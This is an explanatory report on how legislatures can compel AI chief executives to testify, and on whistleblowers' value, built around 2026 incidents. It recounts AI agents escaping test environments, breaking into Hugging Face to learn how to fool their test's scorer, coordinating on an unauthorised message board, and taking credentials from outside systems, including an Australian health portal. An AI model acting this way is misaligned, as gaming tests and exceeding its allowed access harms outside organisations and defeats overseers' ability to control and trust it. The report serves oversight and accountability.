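# Testimony by AI Chief Executives and the Role of Whistleblowers in AI Safety

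## Why legislators depend on AI companies and their employees for information

Legislators who want to know how dangerous advanced AI systems are, and what has already gone wrong with them, mostly have to get that information from the companies that build them. A chief executive can testify, answering legislators' questions on the company's behalf, and a current or former employee can disclose what they know without the company's permission. Both sources matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The two discussed most often in this report are OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, and Anthropic, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei.

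Both companies are American, so much depends on the US Congress. Its two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, do most of their questioning through committees, which are chaired by the chamber's majority party. Republicans hold both majorities until 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over after winning both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the majority has the power to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to appear or to hand over documents. Democrats also plan a series of AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), after a Republican Congress that declined to restrict the technology. The people drafting those bills will need information that is mostly stored on company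 servers.

### What the companies hold

A frontier developer tests its models before release, and it also builds models that it never releases. It keeps the test results, step-by-step transcripts of what a model did, and the reports that staff write when something goes wrong. Anyone can learn something about a released model by using it, but outsiders have no comparable way to learn about unreleased models or what the internal records contain. An inspector can test a river for pollution from a chemical plant, but an unreleased model leaves no such evidence outside the company unless it gets out.

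Legislators get their information about AI companies from what the companies publish, what they volunteer in private, what committees compel them to disclose, and what insiders reveal. When a company publishes or volunteers information, it also chooses which facts to share and when. In July 2026, for example, Altman arranged to brief lawmakers and the Trump administration on OpenAI's next models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Federal agencies do not seem to have much better access to information than Congress. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give the government's cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. In a single reply to Van Hollen and another senator, OpenAI's spokesman pointed to the report the company had already published, according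 to Scripps News.

### The incidents of July 2026

That report concerned the event that shows this dependence most clearly. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. Their test environment should have had no route to the open internet, but they found one, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

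Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first public account, appeared on 16 July and attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system without naming an owner. OpenAI did not know whose system it was either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data, according to the company's later report, cited in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and investigators connected OpenAI to the break-in on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day.

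OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. Within a day, staff had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious one, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and managed to reach two, neither of which had noticed anything. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The public learned of these intrusions because OpenAI had disclosed a separate one, and it is not obvious that anyone would have looked for them otherwise.

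OpenAI's account kept changing. Its July post described models searching for the answers to their test and did not mention earlier trouble. On 5 August OpenAI staff told a security conference that the activity behind the breach had begun in May. On 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that an internal team had seen signs in late May: an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant, and that the tests resumed. Until then the public had understood that one or two agents were involved, but an outside review put the number at roughly 700, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported.

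OpenAI was not necessarily concealing anything. It labelled its July findings preliminary and was still investigating. But a senator who questioned Altman in the last week of July would have asked about a much smaller event than the one that had occurred, and Altman might not have been able to correct the senator.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

The outside review is the closest thing to an independent account of the OpenAI incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried it out at OpenAI's request. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually frank about what they could and could not do.

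They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. They read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, along with a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI let them use one of its models for free for the analysis.

The limits start with the dates. OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. That left out the first signs in May. It also left out the days after 13 July, when agents were still working their way through OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had added. The reviewers did not examine:

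- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how far the security compromise went;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good.

The reviewers' access was also partial. The model behind about 95% of the agents was an internal research prototype that they could not query at all, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. They had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's systems and had to ask for datasets. OpenAI selected the first batch of about 285 transcripts, and the reviewers received a much fuller set only for their third visit. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that the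 model misled them.

OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement. The reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they flag it. One flagged redaction concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's own report before it was released, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

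Even on these terms, the six-day review was better than none. It established the scale of the event and corrected the earlier account of the agents' motive. It found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it, and only secondarily to get answers. The reviewers called the exercise an excellent precedent. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, one that traced such behaviour to its causes in training, could take weeks or months. Outsiders had seen less at Anthropic by that summer. When the company disclosed its incidents, it was only in talks with METR about a review. It promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. On 10 August, 23 members of the House complained that Anthropic had "yet to release the relevant logs", MeriTalk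 reported.

The review did not establish who at OpenAI knew what in May and June, or why the testing went on, which is probably what a legislator would most want to ask. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. OpenAI says the people who saw the signs were not the people who handled the July security incident. The reviewers had not determined when OpenAI became aware, as MeriTalk observed, but someone inside the company presumably can.

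### What an executive and an employee can each reveal

A chief executive such as Altman can give legislators part of the information they need. He knows what reached the top of the company and what the company decided, can order staff to produce documents, and can make promises that legislators may later hold the company to. But chief executives can pass on only what others have told them. On 17 July, for example, Altman could have sworn in good faith that no OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. Chief executives also have to consider their lawyers and investors, and sometimes have an incentive to say they remember little.

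A recent example involves the chip maker Nvidia. On 1 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent a long private session with members of two House committees, who wanted to know how restricted chips had reached China. The Republican chairman Brian Mast told reporters that the phrases they heard most were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". The next day the same committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel. WXXI News' *Nvidia's Huang to tell Senate he 'did not see clearly'* (2026) reported that, by the lawmakers' account, he contradicted Huang and brought up a relevant conversation that Huang had not mentioned. These accounts come from politicians describing closed sessions, so they should be read with some caution. Still, the committees needed a second person from Nvidia to find the gaps in Huang's answers.

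The general counsel appeared with the company's knowledge. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, usually against the company's wishes. Whistleblowers may know a great deal about one test but very little about strategy. A member of the OpenAI team that saw the signs in late May could tell a committee what the team wrote down, whom it told and what response it got. The committee would also learn which documents to demand, which is hard to work out from outside the company.

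An employee's view is narrow, though. An engineer can mistake a problem that colleagues have already fixed for one that managers are ignoring, and someone who has left the company cannot report firsthand on what happened afterward. Some insiders offer a judgement about the company but no documents, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Speaking up also risks retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or any other harm that a company inflicts because someone made a disclosure. That risk silences people who have something to report.

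The setting affects how useful either kind of witness is to legislators. At a hearing, witnesses answer a legislative committee's questions on the record, usually in public. They may have to testify under oath, and those who then knowingly lie risk prosecution for perjury. A briefing is an informal, usually private meeting where company staff or experts tell legislators what they think legislators should know, normally with no published record. Altman's July appointment was for a briefing. A transcribed interview falls between the two, with committee members or staff asking questions in private while a reporter records every word.

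### Four meanings of a "requirement" to testify

People who say that Congress should require AI chief executives to testify may have any of four quite different things in mind.

A political demand is the weakest way for legislators to seek information from AI companies. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for immediate hearings with Altman and Amodei. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that members of the minority can write such letters and send companies questions with deadlines, but only the Speaker could make the hearings happen. AI chief executives regularly face such demands, and ignoring one brings them some bad press.

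An invitation to testify is more serious when it is backed by the threat of a subpoena. In November three Republican committee chairmen gave Huang until 8 p.m. on the 13th to agree in writing to a transcribed interview or face a subpoena, according to IANS (2026). He came. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee similarly approved a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to be used if he fails to appear on 17 December, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Nothing in the law stops a chairman from treating the head of an AI developer the same way. The letters that Altman and Amodei received after the July incidents set deadlines for answers and documents, but press accounts of them mention no such threat.

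A subpoena turns the request into a legal order. Defying it is contempt, an offence Congress has procedures for punishing. Committees can subpoena AI executives, like nearly everyone else, and Democratic chairs will hold that power from January. But the letters sent to Altman and Amodei after July were only requests, which a chief executive can legally decline.

The last possibility is a law that requires the holder of a given post to testify at fixed intervals, regardless of who chairs the committee or whether there has been a scandal. Such a law requires the chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to testify twice a year. No US statute requires this of the head of an AI company. On 30 November Amodei urged Congress to require risk assessments from developers and to embed outside evaluators in their companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Those duties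 would fall on Anthropic as a company, and neither would require Amodei himself to answer a committee's questions.

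## How Congress can make a chief executive appear

Altman and Amodei have no standing duty to testify before Congress, so a committee that wants to hear from either of them must persuade or compel him. Most executives who testify do so by agreement, partly because they know the committee could try to compel them if they refused. But a subpoena can be slow to enforce and may not produce testimony.

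| Step | Who decides | Vote needed | How a company can delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The committee's chair | None | Plead a full calendar; offer a deputy or a private briefing |
| Letter with a deadline | Any member of either party | None | Answer late, in part or not at all |
| Subpoena | In most House committees, the chair alone; in many Senate committees, the chair with the senior minority member's consent, or the whole committee | None, or a committee majority | Refuse to accept delivery; bargain over dates and scope; hand over documents in instalments |
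| Contempt | The committee, then the full House or Senate | A majority each time, though opponents in the Senate can force a 60-vote hurdle | Offer partial compliance just before the vote |
| Enforcement | Federal prosecutors for a criminal charge; a judge in a civil suit | None for a prosecution; usually a vote of the chamber for a civil suit | File motions and appeals until the Congress ends |

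### What the minority can do

Minority members chair no committees, so they have little power to make a witness appear. House rules let them call witnesses for at least one day of a hearing, but those witnesses have to be willing. They can also move at a committee meeting to issue a subpoena, but the majority normally votes such motions down.

Occasionally a minority member wins a subpoena vote because some of the majority defect. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, moved in a House subcommittee to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Three Republicans voted with her, and the motion passed 8–2. A minority member who wanted to compel an AI executive to testify would need similar defections, on a committee that was already meeting.

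### Serving a subpoena

In 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted five technology chief executives to testify at a hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Shou Chew of TikTok agreed, but Jason Citron of Discord, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Linda Yaccarino of X did not. After weeks of negotiation, the committee subpoenaed those three on 20 November. Discord and X declined to accept the subpoenas on their executives' behalf, so the committee enlisted the US Marshals Service to deliver them.

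The committee had planned the hearing for 6 December, but the resistance delayed it by eight weeks. All five appeared on 31 January 2024, and nobody had to vote on contempt.

### The legislative-purpose test

A congressional subpoena must help Congress make laws or check how existing laws and agencies are working. Congress has no general power to investigate people, so a company that wants to fight a subpoena will look first at whether the subpoena serves one of these purposes.

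Congress's power to compel testimony is long established. In the 1920s an Ohio banker, the brother of a former attorney general, ignored a Senate subpoena, and the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), reasoning that a legislature cannot legislate well without information and that the people who have it often won't volunteer it.

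The Supreme Court limited Congress's power to compel testimony in *Watkins v. United States* (1957). John Watkins, a union organiser, answered a House committee's questions about himself but would not name people who had left the Communist Party. The Court threw out his contempt conviction because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating or how its questions were relevant. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure".

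*Watkins* is hard to use to block a subpoena in advance, however, because of *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975). A Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffee houses for anti-war soldiers, and the group sued to block the subpoena. The Court ruled that the suit was barred by the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which shields members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. It also said that judges should not examine the members' motives, and that an inquiry can be legitimate even if it produces no result. If a committee subpoenaed OpenAI, then, the company could not simply sue the committee to block the subpoena. It would have to refuse to comply, risk contempt, and raise its objections as a defendant.

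The purpose test is not much of an obstacle when the subject is AI. According to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*, a bill already before Congress would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Questions about how agents escaped a test are directly relevant to that bill. An executive would have a better case for refusing to discuss, say, his friendships, and he could insist that the committee explain why a question was pertinent before he answered it.

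### What a witness may withhold

The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give testimony that could help convict them. Companies, including OpenAI, do not have this right, and Altman could not use his own to withhold OpenAI's files. He could use it to refuse to answer questions at a hearing, though committees generally expect a witness to appear and claim it question by question.

A committee can compel testimony from a witness who invokes the Fifth Amendment by granting immunity. Two-thirds of the full committee must vote for it, the committee must notify the attorney general, and a federal court then orders the witness to testify. Prosecutors may not use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the witness, which can ruin a prosecution. In 1990 an appeals court vacated Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because his immunised testimony to Congress might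 have influenced the witnesses at his trial. A committee that wants an executive's account of an incident might have to accept a lower chance that the executive is convicted over it.

The law is less clear on whether witnesses can withhold their lawyers' advice. Congress has long maintained that the attorney–client privilege, which judges developed for use in court, does not bind it. The Supreme Court remarked in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep that privilege, but the Court did not need to settle the point to decide the case. Committees usually handle such claims case by case. This matters for AI incidents because a company whose lawyers run the internal investigation can claim the privilege for much of what they find.

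Trade secrets have no comparable protection. A committee can demand them, and the Speech or Debate Clause would protect a member who read them out in a hearing. In practice, the committee and the company usually negotiate over who may see the material. In a letter seeking documents about chatbots and children, Senator Josh Hawley offered AI companies a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material (reproduced in Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Some AI records also deserve secrecy for reasons unrelated to the company's profits. For example, an attacker might learn how to break into a live system by reading a transcript of an agent doing it.

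### Contempt and enforcement

An executive who defies a congressional subpoena commits a misdemeanour under 2 U.S.C. 192. The offence covers failing to appear, refusing to answer a pertinent question and withholding documents. It carries one to twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000. The federal courts in Washington do not accept following a lawyer's advice as a defence.

Under 2 U.S.C. 194, after the committee and the full chamber have voted, the Speaker or the Senate's presiding officer certifies the refusal to the US attorney, whose "duty" is to bring the matter before a grand jury. The Justice Department has maintained since the 1980s that its prosecutors may decline, and they have sometimes done so.

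In late 2021 the House referred two of Donald Trump's former aides for prosecution after they defied the committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. Prosecutors charged Steve Bannon within weeks but never charged Mark Meadows, who had handed over some documents before he stopped cooperating. Even with the quick charge, the committee never got Bannon's testimony. The House voted to refer him on 21 October 2021, a jury convicted him in July 2022, and he began a four-month sentence in July 2024, about eighteen months after the committee disbanded.

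A civil suit is a better tool for a committee that wants answers. Since 1978 a statute has let the Senate's lawyers ask the federal district court in Washington to order a private witness to comply. If the witness defies the order, the court can impose fines or jail until the witness complies. The House has no equivalent statute, but it can authorise its lawyers to sue.

The Senate used this route against the technology executive Carl Ferrer, who ran Backpage, a classified-advertising site that a Senate subcommittee was investigating over sex trafficking. Ferrer skipped a hearing in November 2015 and withheld documents. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to sue, and a judge ordered him to hand over the documents that August. The subcommittee published its findings in January 2017. Ferrer appeared before it that month and invoked the Fifth Amendment. The senators got the documents within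 about a year but never got his testimony, and enforcement can probably achieve about the same in other cases.

Each chamber can also arrest and detain a witness on its own authority, as the Senate did in *McGrain*, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

### Ralph de la Torre's refusal

In 2024 Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of Steward Health Care, refused to appear, and the Senate took the strongest action it could against him. Steward, a chain of about thirty hospitals, had gone bankrupt in May of that year. Senators wanted him to explain how he had made a fortune from hospitals that were running short of supplies.

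On 25 July the Senate health committee, chaired by the Vermont independent Bernie Sanders, voted 20–1 to investigate and 16–4 to subpoena him for a hearing on 12 September. On 4 September his lawyers wrote that he would not attend and asked for a postponement, arguing that a court order in the bankruptcy prevented him from speaking about the company. The committee refused, and he did not appear. His lawyers then said he was also relying on the Fifth Amendment.

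On 19 September the committee voted 20–0 for two resolutions, one to sue him and one to refer him for criminal prosecution. The full Senate adopted the criminal resolution on 25 September by unanimous consent, which a single senator's objection would have blocked. It was the Senate's first finding of criminal contempt in more than fifty years. The process took two months from subpoena to contempt, which is about as fast as the Senate moves.

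The decision on whether to charge de la Torre then passed to prosecutors. He sued the committee's members on 30 September, claiming that they were punishing him for using a constitutional right, although *Eastland* gives members a strong defence against such suits. He stepped down as chief executive the next day. A year after the referral, the Senate had embarrassed him and created a legal problem for him, but it still had no testimony from him. No contempt charge had become public, but prosecutors generally have five years to bring one, so the case could stay open until September 2029.

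Refusing to appear would presumably hurt an AI executive more than it hurt de la Torre. His company was already bankrupt and he was about to leave, while Altman and Amodei need investors, government customers and policymakers who will listen to their views on regulation. But they also have more to lose from testifying under oath while other authorities are investigating.

### Lying to Congress

Two statutes cover executives who appear but mislead a committee. One is the perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. 1621, which applies only to testimony under oath. Prosecutors must show that the witness told a properly constituted committee something material that he did not believe. They must prove the lie with two witnesses, or with one witness and supporting evidence.

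The government must also prove that the statement was false. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction in 1973 because it is the questioner's job to notice an evasive answer and press for a better one. A senator with five minutes and a prepared list of questions may well miss such an answer.

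The false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, requires no oath. It covers letters and private interviews as well as hearings, and it also covers schemes to conceal a material fact. In 2018, Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen pleaded guilty under this law to making false statements in a letter to two congressional committees about a property project in Moscow. Perjury and false statements each carry up to five years in prison in ordinary cases, and for both, prosecutors must show that the person knew the statement was false. Without a document or a colleague's testimony, it is very difficult to prove that a witness who said "I do not recall" did remember.

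Section 1001 applies to a congressional inquiry only if the inquiry has the authority of a committee, a subcommittee or another official body of Congress. This limit affects the AI letters, because a group of members writing on their own probably does not qualify. A company that gave such a group false answers would risk its reputation, but perhaps little else.

### The letters of August 2026

After the July incidents, members of Congress used only the two weakest steps. The first request came from Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, who asked Altman for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Ogles had the standing to press for more than a briefing.

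On 10 August Democrats sent three more letters. In one, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Johnson for hearings where the chief executives would answer under oath and independent experts would also speak. Johnson was not an obvious ally, because he had met Altman in June, as Stanciuc reported, and afterwards praised the meeting and described a "light touch" framework for AI. His spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk's questions about the letter.

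The other letters went to the companies. Press counts of the signatories differ, but the letter to OpenAI, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published, has 29 signatures, and the letter to Anthropic has 22, not the 23 that MeriTalk reported. In both letters, the members asked for public release of the logs and set a deadline of 24 August.

The members asked OpenAI 23 questions, many with several parts. These included when the company first learned that its models could get out of test environments, how often models had reached the internet without permission, and whether any model had left instructions for later ones. The last question was what OpenAI still did not know. The members asked Anthropic 17 questions. One concerned the company's explanation that its models had believed the internet was simulated, which seemed to rest on the models' written reasoning. The members noted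 that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested the explanation in any other way (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). These are good questions, better than most that executives get at hearings.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It mostly pointed to material that was already public: a conference talk, a blog post, and reports by METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. In his response of 2 September, Casar (2026) called this insufficient and listed what was missing, including:

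- how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorisation during training or testing;
- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported;
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety rules before the tests began;
- whether the company had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident;
- what had happened to the credentials and data that the models took.

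Casar was no more satisfied with Anthropic, which he wrote had failed to fully answer a majority of the questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside the company could check this while it withheld the logs. He gave both companies until 15 September to answer more fully. There is no public sign that either did, and as a minority member Casar had nothing else to threaten them with.

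### Hawley's investigation

Hawley was better placed because he chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he opened a formal investigation with a letter to Altman that contained 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The letter asked why the tests had continued and sought details of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, according to Mother Jones. It also requested a broad range of documents, including source code, internal communications, logs and the company's agreements with its outside reviewers, according to MeriTalk. The same day, Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, sent Altman a separate letter about agents "hijacking public websites to coordinate rogue operations", with a deadline of 24 September, according to TechSpot.

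Hawley's subcommittee then held a hearing on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) mentions no company executive among those testifying. The witness who drew attention, METR president Chris Painter, asked for more public disclosure of incidents. Hawley argued that developers should be liable for harm their products cause, as other manufacturers are. The senators did not agree on what to do next.

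There is no public sign that OpenAI answered Hawley's questions by 1 October or later, though it may have replied privately. Nor is there any public sign that his subcommittee had subpoenaed the company or Altman by 4 December. This looks more like a choice than a shortage of votes, because Democrats on the panel also wanted tougher action and Hawley could probably have had their support. However, he was at odds with much of his own party and with the White House, both of which preferred voluntary commitments.

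California moved faster. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced on the day of Hawley's hearing that he had subpoenaed OpenAI, and the company said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

The day after the November vote, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported that Democrats had 228 House seats, ten more than they needed for a majority, with 68 races still uncalled. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cited an Associated Press estimate of about 255. In the Senate, Democrats and allied independents had at least 54 of the 100 seats, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. They have since chosen Chuck Schumer as the next majority leader, according to Alabama Public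 Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026).

In most House committees, the new Democratic chair will be able to sign a subpoena to Altman or Amodei without a vote. Casar repeated on election day that AI chief executives should testify under oath, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology companies so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests, as The Standard's *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* reported. Even with their party in the majority, both will need a chair's agreement or a committee vote to get a subpoena issued.

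Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his questions to OpenAI will then lack subpoena power unless the Democrat who takes over the subcommittee adopts them. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so new House chairs will have to issue their own.

The later steps change much less. With 54 seats, Senate Democrats would need six Republicans to break a filibuster of a contempt resolution. A House majority could pass one alone, but the referral would go to a Justice Department that answers to Trump until January 2029. Democrats who expect an executive to keep refusing to appear would do better to plan on a civil suit, and to start early enough in 2027 that a judge can rule before the two-year Congress ends.

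## Summoning AI companies before city councils, state legislatures and foreign parliaments

Within a week of Hawley's hearing, the New York City Council and an Australian parliamentary committee each questioned OpenAI and other AI companies in public. The council took sworn testimony from four companies on 5 October 2026, and the committee held its hearing in Sydney the next day. No chief executive appeared at either hearing.

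Most legislatures can order a person to testify, using a subpoena or, in parliaments, an equivalent order called a summons. These orders generally bind only people and companies inside the legislature's own territory, and Altman and Amodei both work in San Francisco.

| Body | Whom it can compel | Penalty for refusing | If the executive is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Council | People and companies present in New York | Costs of up to $50; contempt of court for anyone who then defies a judge's order | The council can pursue the company through its local office, but probably not the executive in person |
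| US state legislatures | People and companies present in the state | Varies; in California, refusal is a misdemeanour | As above |
| UK select committees | Anyone in the UK | In practice, a reprimand from the House of Commons | The summons has no force until the executive enters the UK |
| Canadian parliamentary committees | Anyone in Canada | A reprimand or, in theory, jail, by order of the House of Commons | The summons has no force until the executive enters Canada |
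| Australian parliamentary committees | Anyone in Australia | Up to six months in prison; fines of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company | The summons has no force until the executive enters Australia |
| European Parliament committees | No private person or company | Loss of lobbyists' access badges | The committee can only invite |

California's legislature is better placed than any other state's to summon AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. It has also used subpoenas against large companies from outside the state. In 2001 a state senate committee investigating electricity prices voted to hold Enron, a Texas energy company, in contempt for withholding documents, and Enron challenged the subpoena in court.

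### The New York City Council hearing

In September 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, called a rare meeting of all 51 members to question AI companies about ten bills and the risks of their technology. She wanted Altman and the heads of the other companies to testify (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). She argued that companies employing tens of thousands of New Yorkers could come to City Hall and answer to the city, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*.

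The council had rarely forced anyone to appear. In August, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) reported that Menin had issued no subpoenas in eight months as speaker. Losing a court fight over a subpoena also weakens a council's later threats. Alex Camarda of Reinvent Albany, a New York government watchdog, told City & State that threatening a subpoena can be more useful than issuing one.

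OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after Menin's office warned them about subpoenas, while Meta had already accepted, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok chatbot, did not respond to the council's requests, and the council then subpoenaed Musk or another representative of the unit. SpaceX replied that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

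Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The other three companies sent policy officials: Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta. The New York City Council advertised the session as the companies' first public testimony under oath since the recent incident reports. It lasted nearly ten hours, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*.

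Menin asked each official to put a number on the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Dwyer replied that she did not know and did not think the number mattered, because a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Menin called this "flippant at best". But nobody could have checked any number Dwyer gave. More usefully, she also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that it will stay under human control. A council member could have asked her whether OpenAI had made that case for the models that broke into Hugging Face, and asked to see it.

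Menin also asked who would be liable if a model caused a death or serious financial loss, and was frustrated by the lack of direct answers, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026). Friend answered that what is illegal without AI is still illegal with it. Menin also asked all four officials to commit under oath to withholding any model that failed an internal or outside safety test, according to Swissinfo's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York sobre los riesgos*.

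Three former employees were much blunter. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He blamed a start-up habit of breaking things and fixing them later. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, urged the companies to be more open and to slow development of the leading models. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, was asked about competition with China and said that the United States might be building its own adversary, an AI that does not share human aims. These statements were mostly forecasts and opinions about the industry, which may be right but gave council members little to check against the company officials' testimony.

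### SpaceX's late appearance

After the hearing, the council notified SpaceX that it would ask the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, to enforce the subpoena. Two days after the council announced this step, SpaceX agreed to testify, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. On 16 October, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, SpaceX's senior director of global government affairs, answered questions from the council's technology committee by video link.

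Castillo Madrid told the council little and would not discuss the dismissal of Devin Kim, a former employee who had told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Menin said it had taken her only seconds to see Grok produce sexualised images with her face, and she called the company's testimony not credible, as El Diario NY's *Nueva York exige respuestas claras a SpaceX ante los riesgos* (2026) reported. Kim's claim concerned a specific company policy, so the committee could ask the company about it and request documents.

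The technology committee's chair, Carmen De La Rosa, said that the council would keep working on legislation. The ten bills, which include mandatory third-party checks of some AI systems and a reward for whistleblowers, were still pending on 26 October, when the US Chamber of Commerce submitted written objections. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued that the bills define AI so broadly that they could cover routine office software, and that some would make companies comply with standards that do not exist yet. Tomkowitz also questioned whether the city needs its own rules now that New York State has passed a law on frontier developers.

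### The Australian hearing

The hearing in Sydney was about an incident on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into a non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending on medicines for skin disease in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it ran commands on the government's system, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached medical records.

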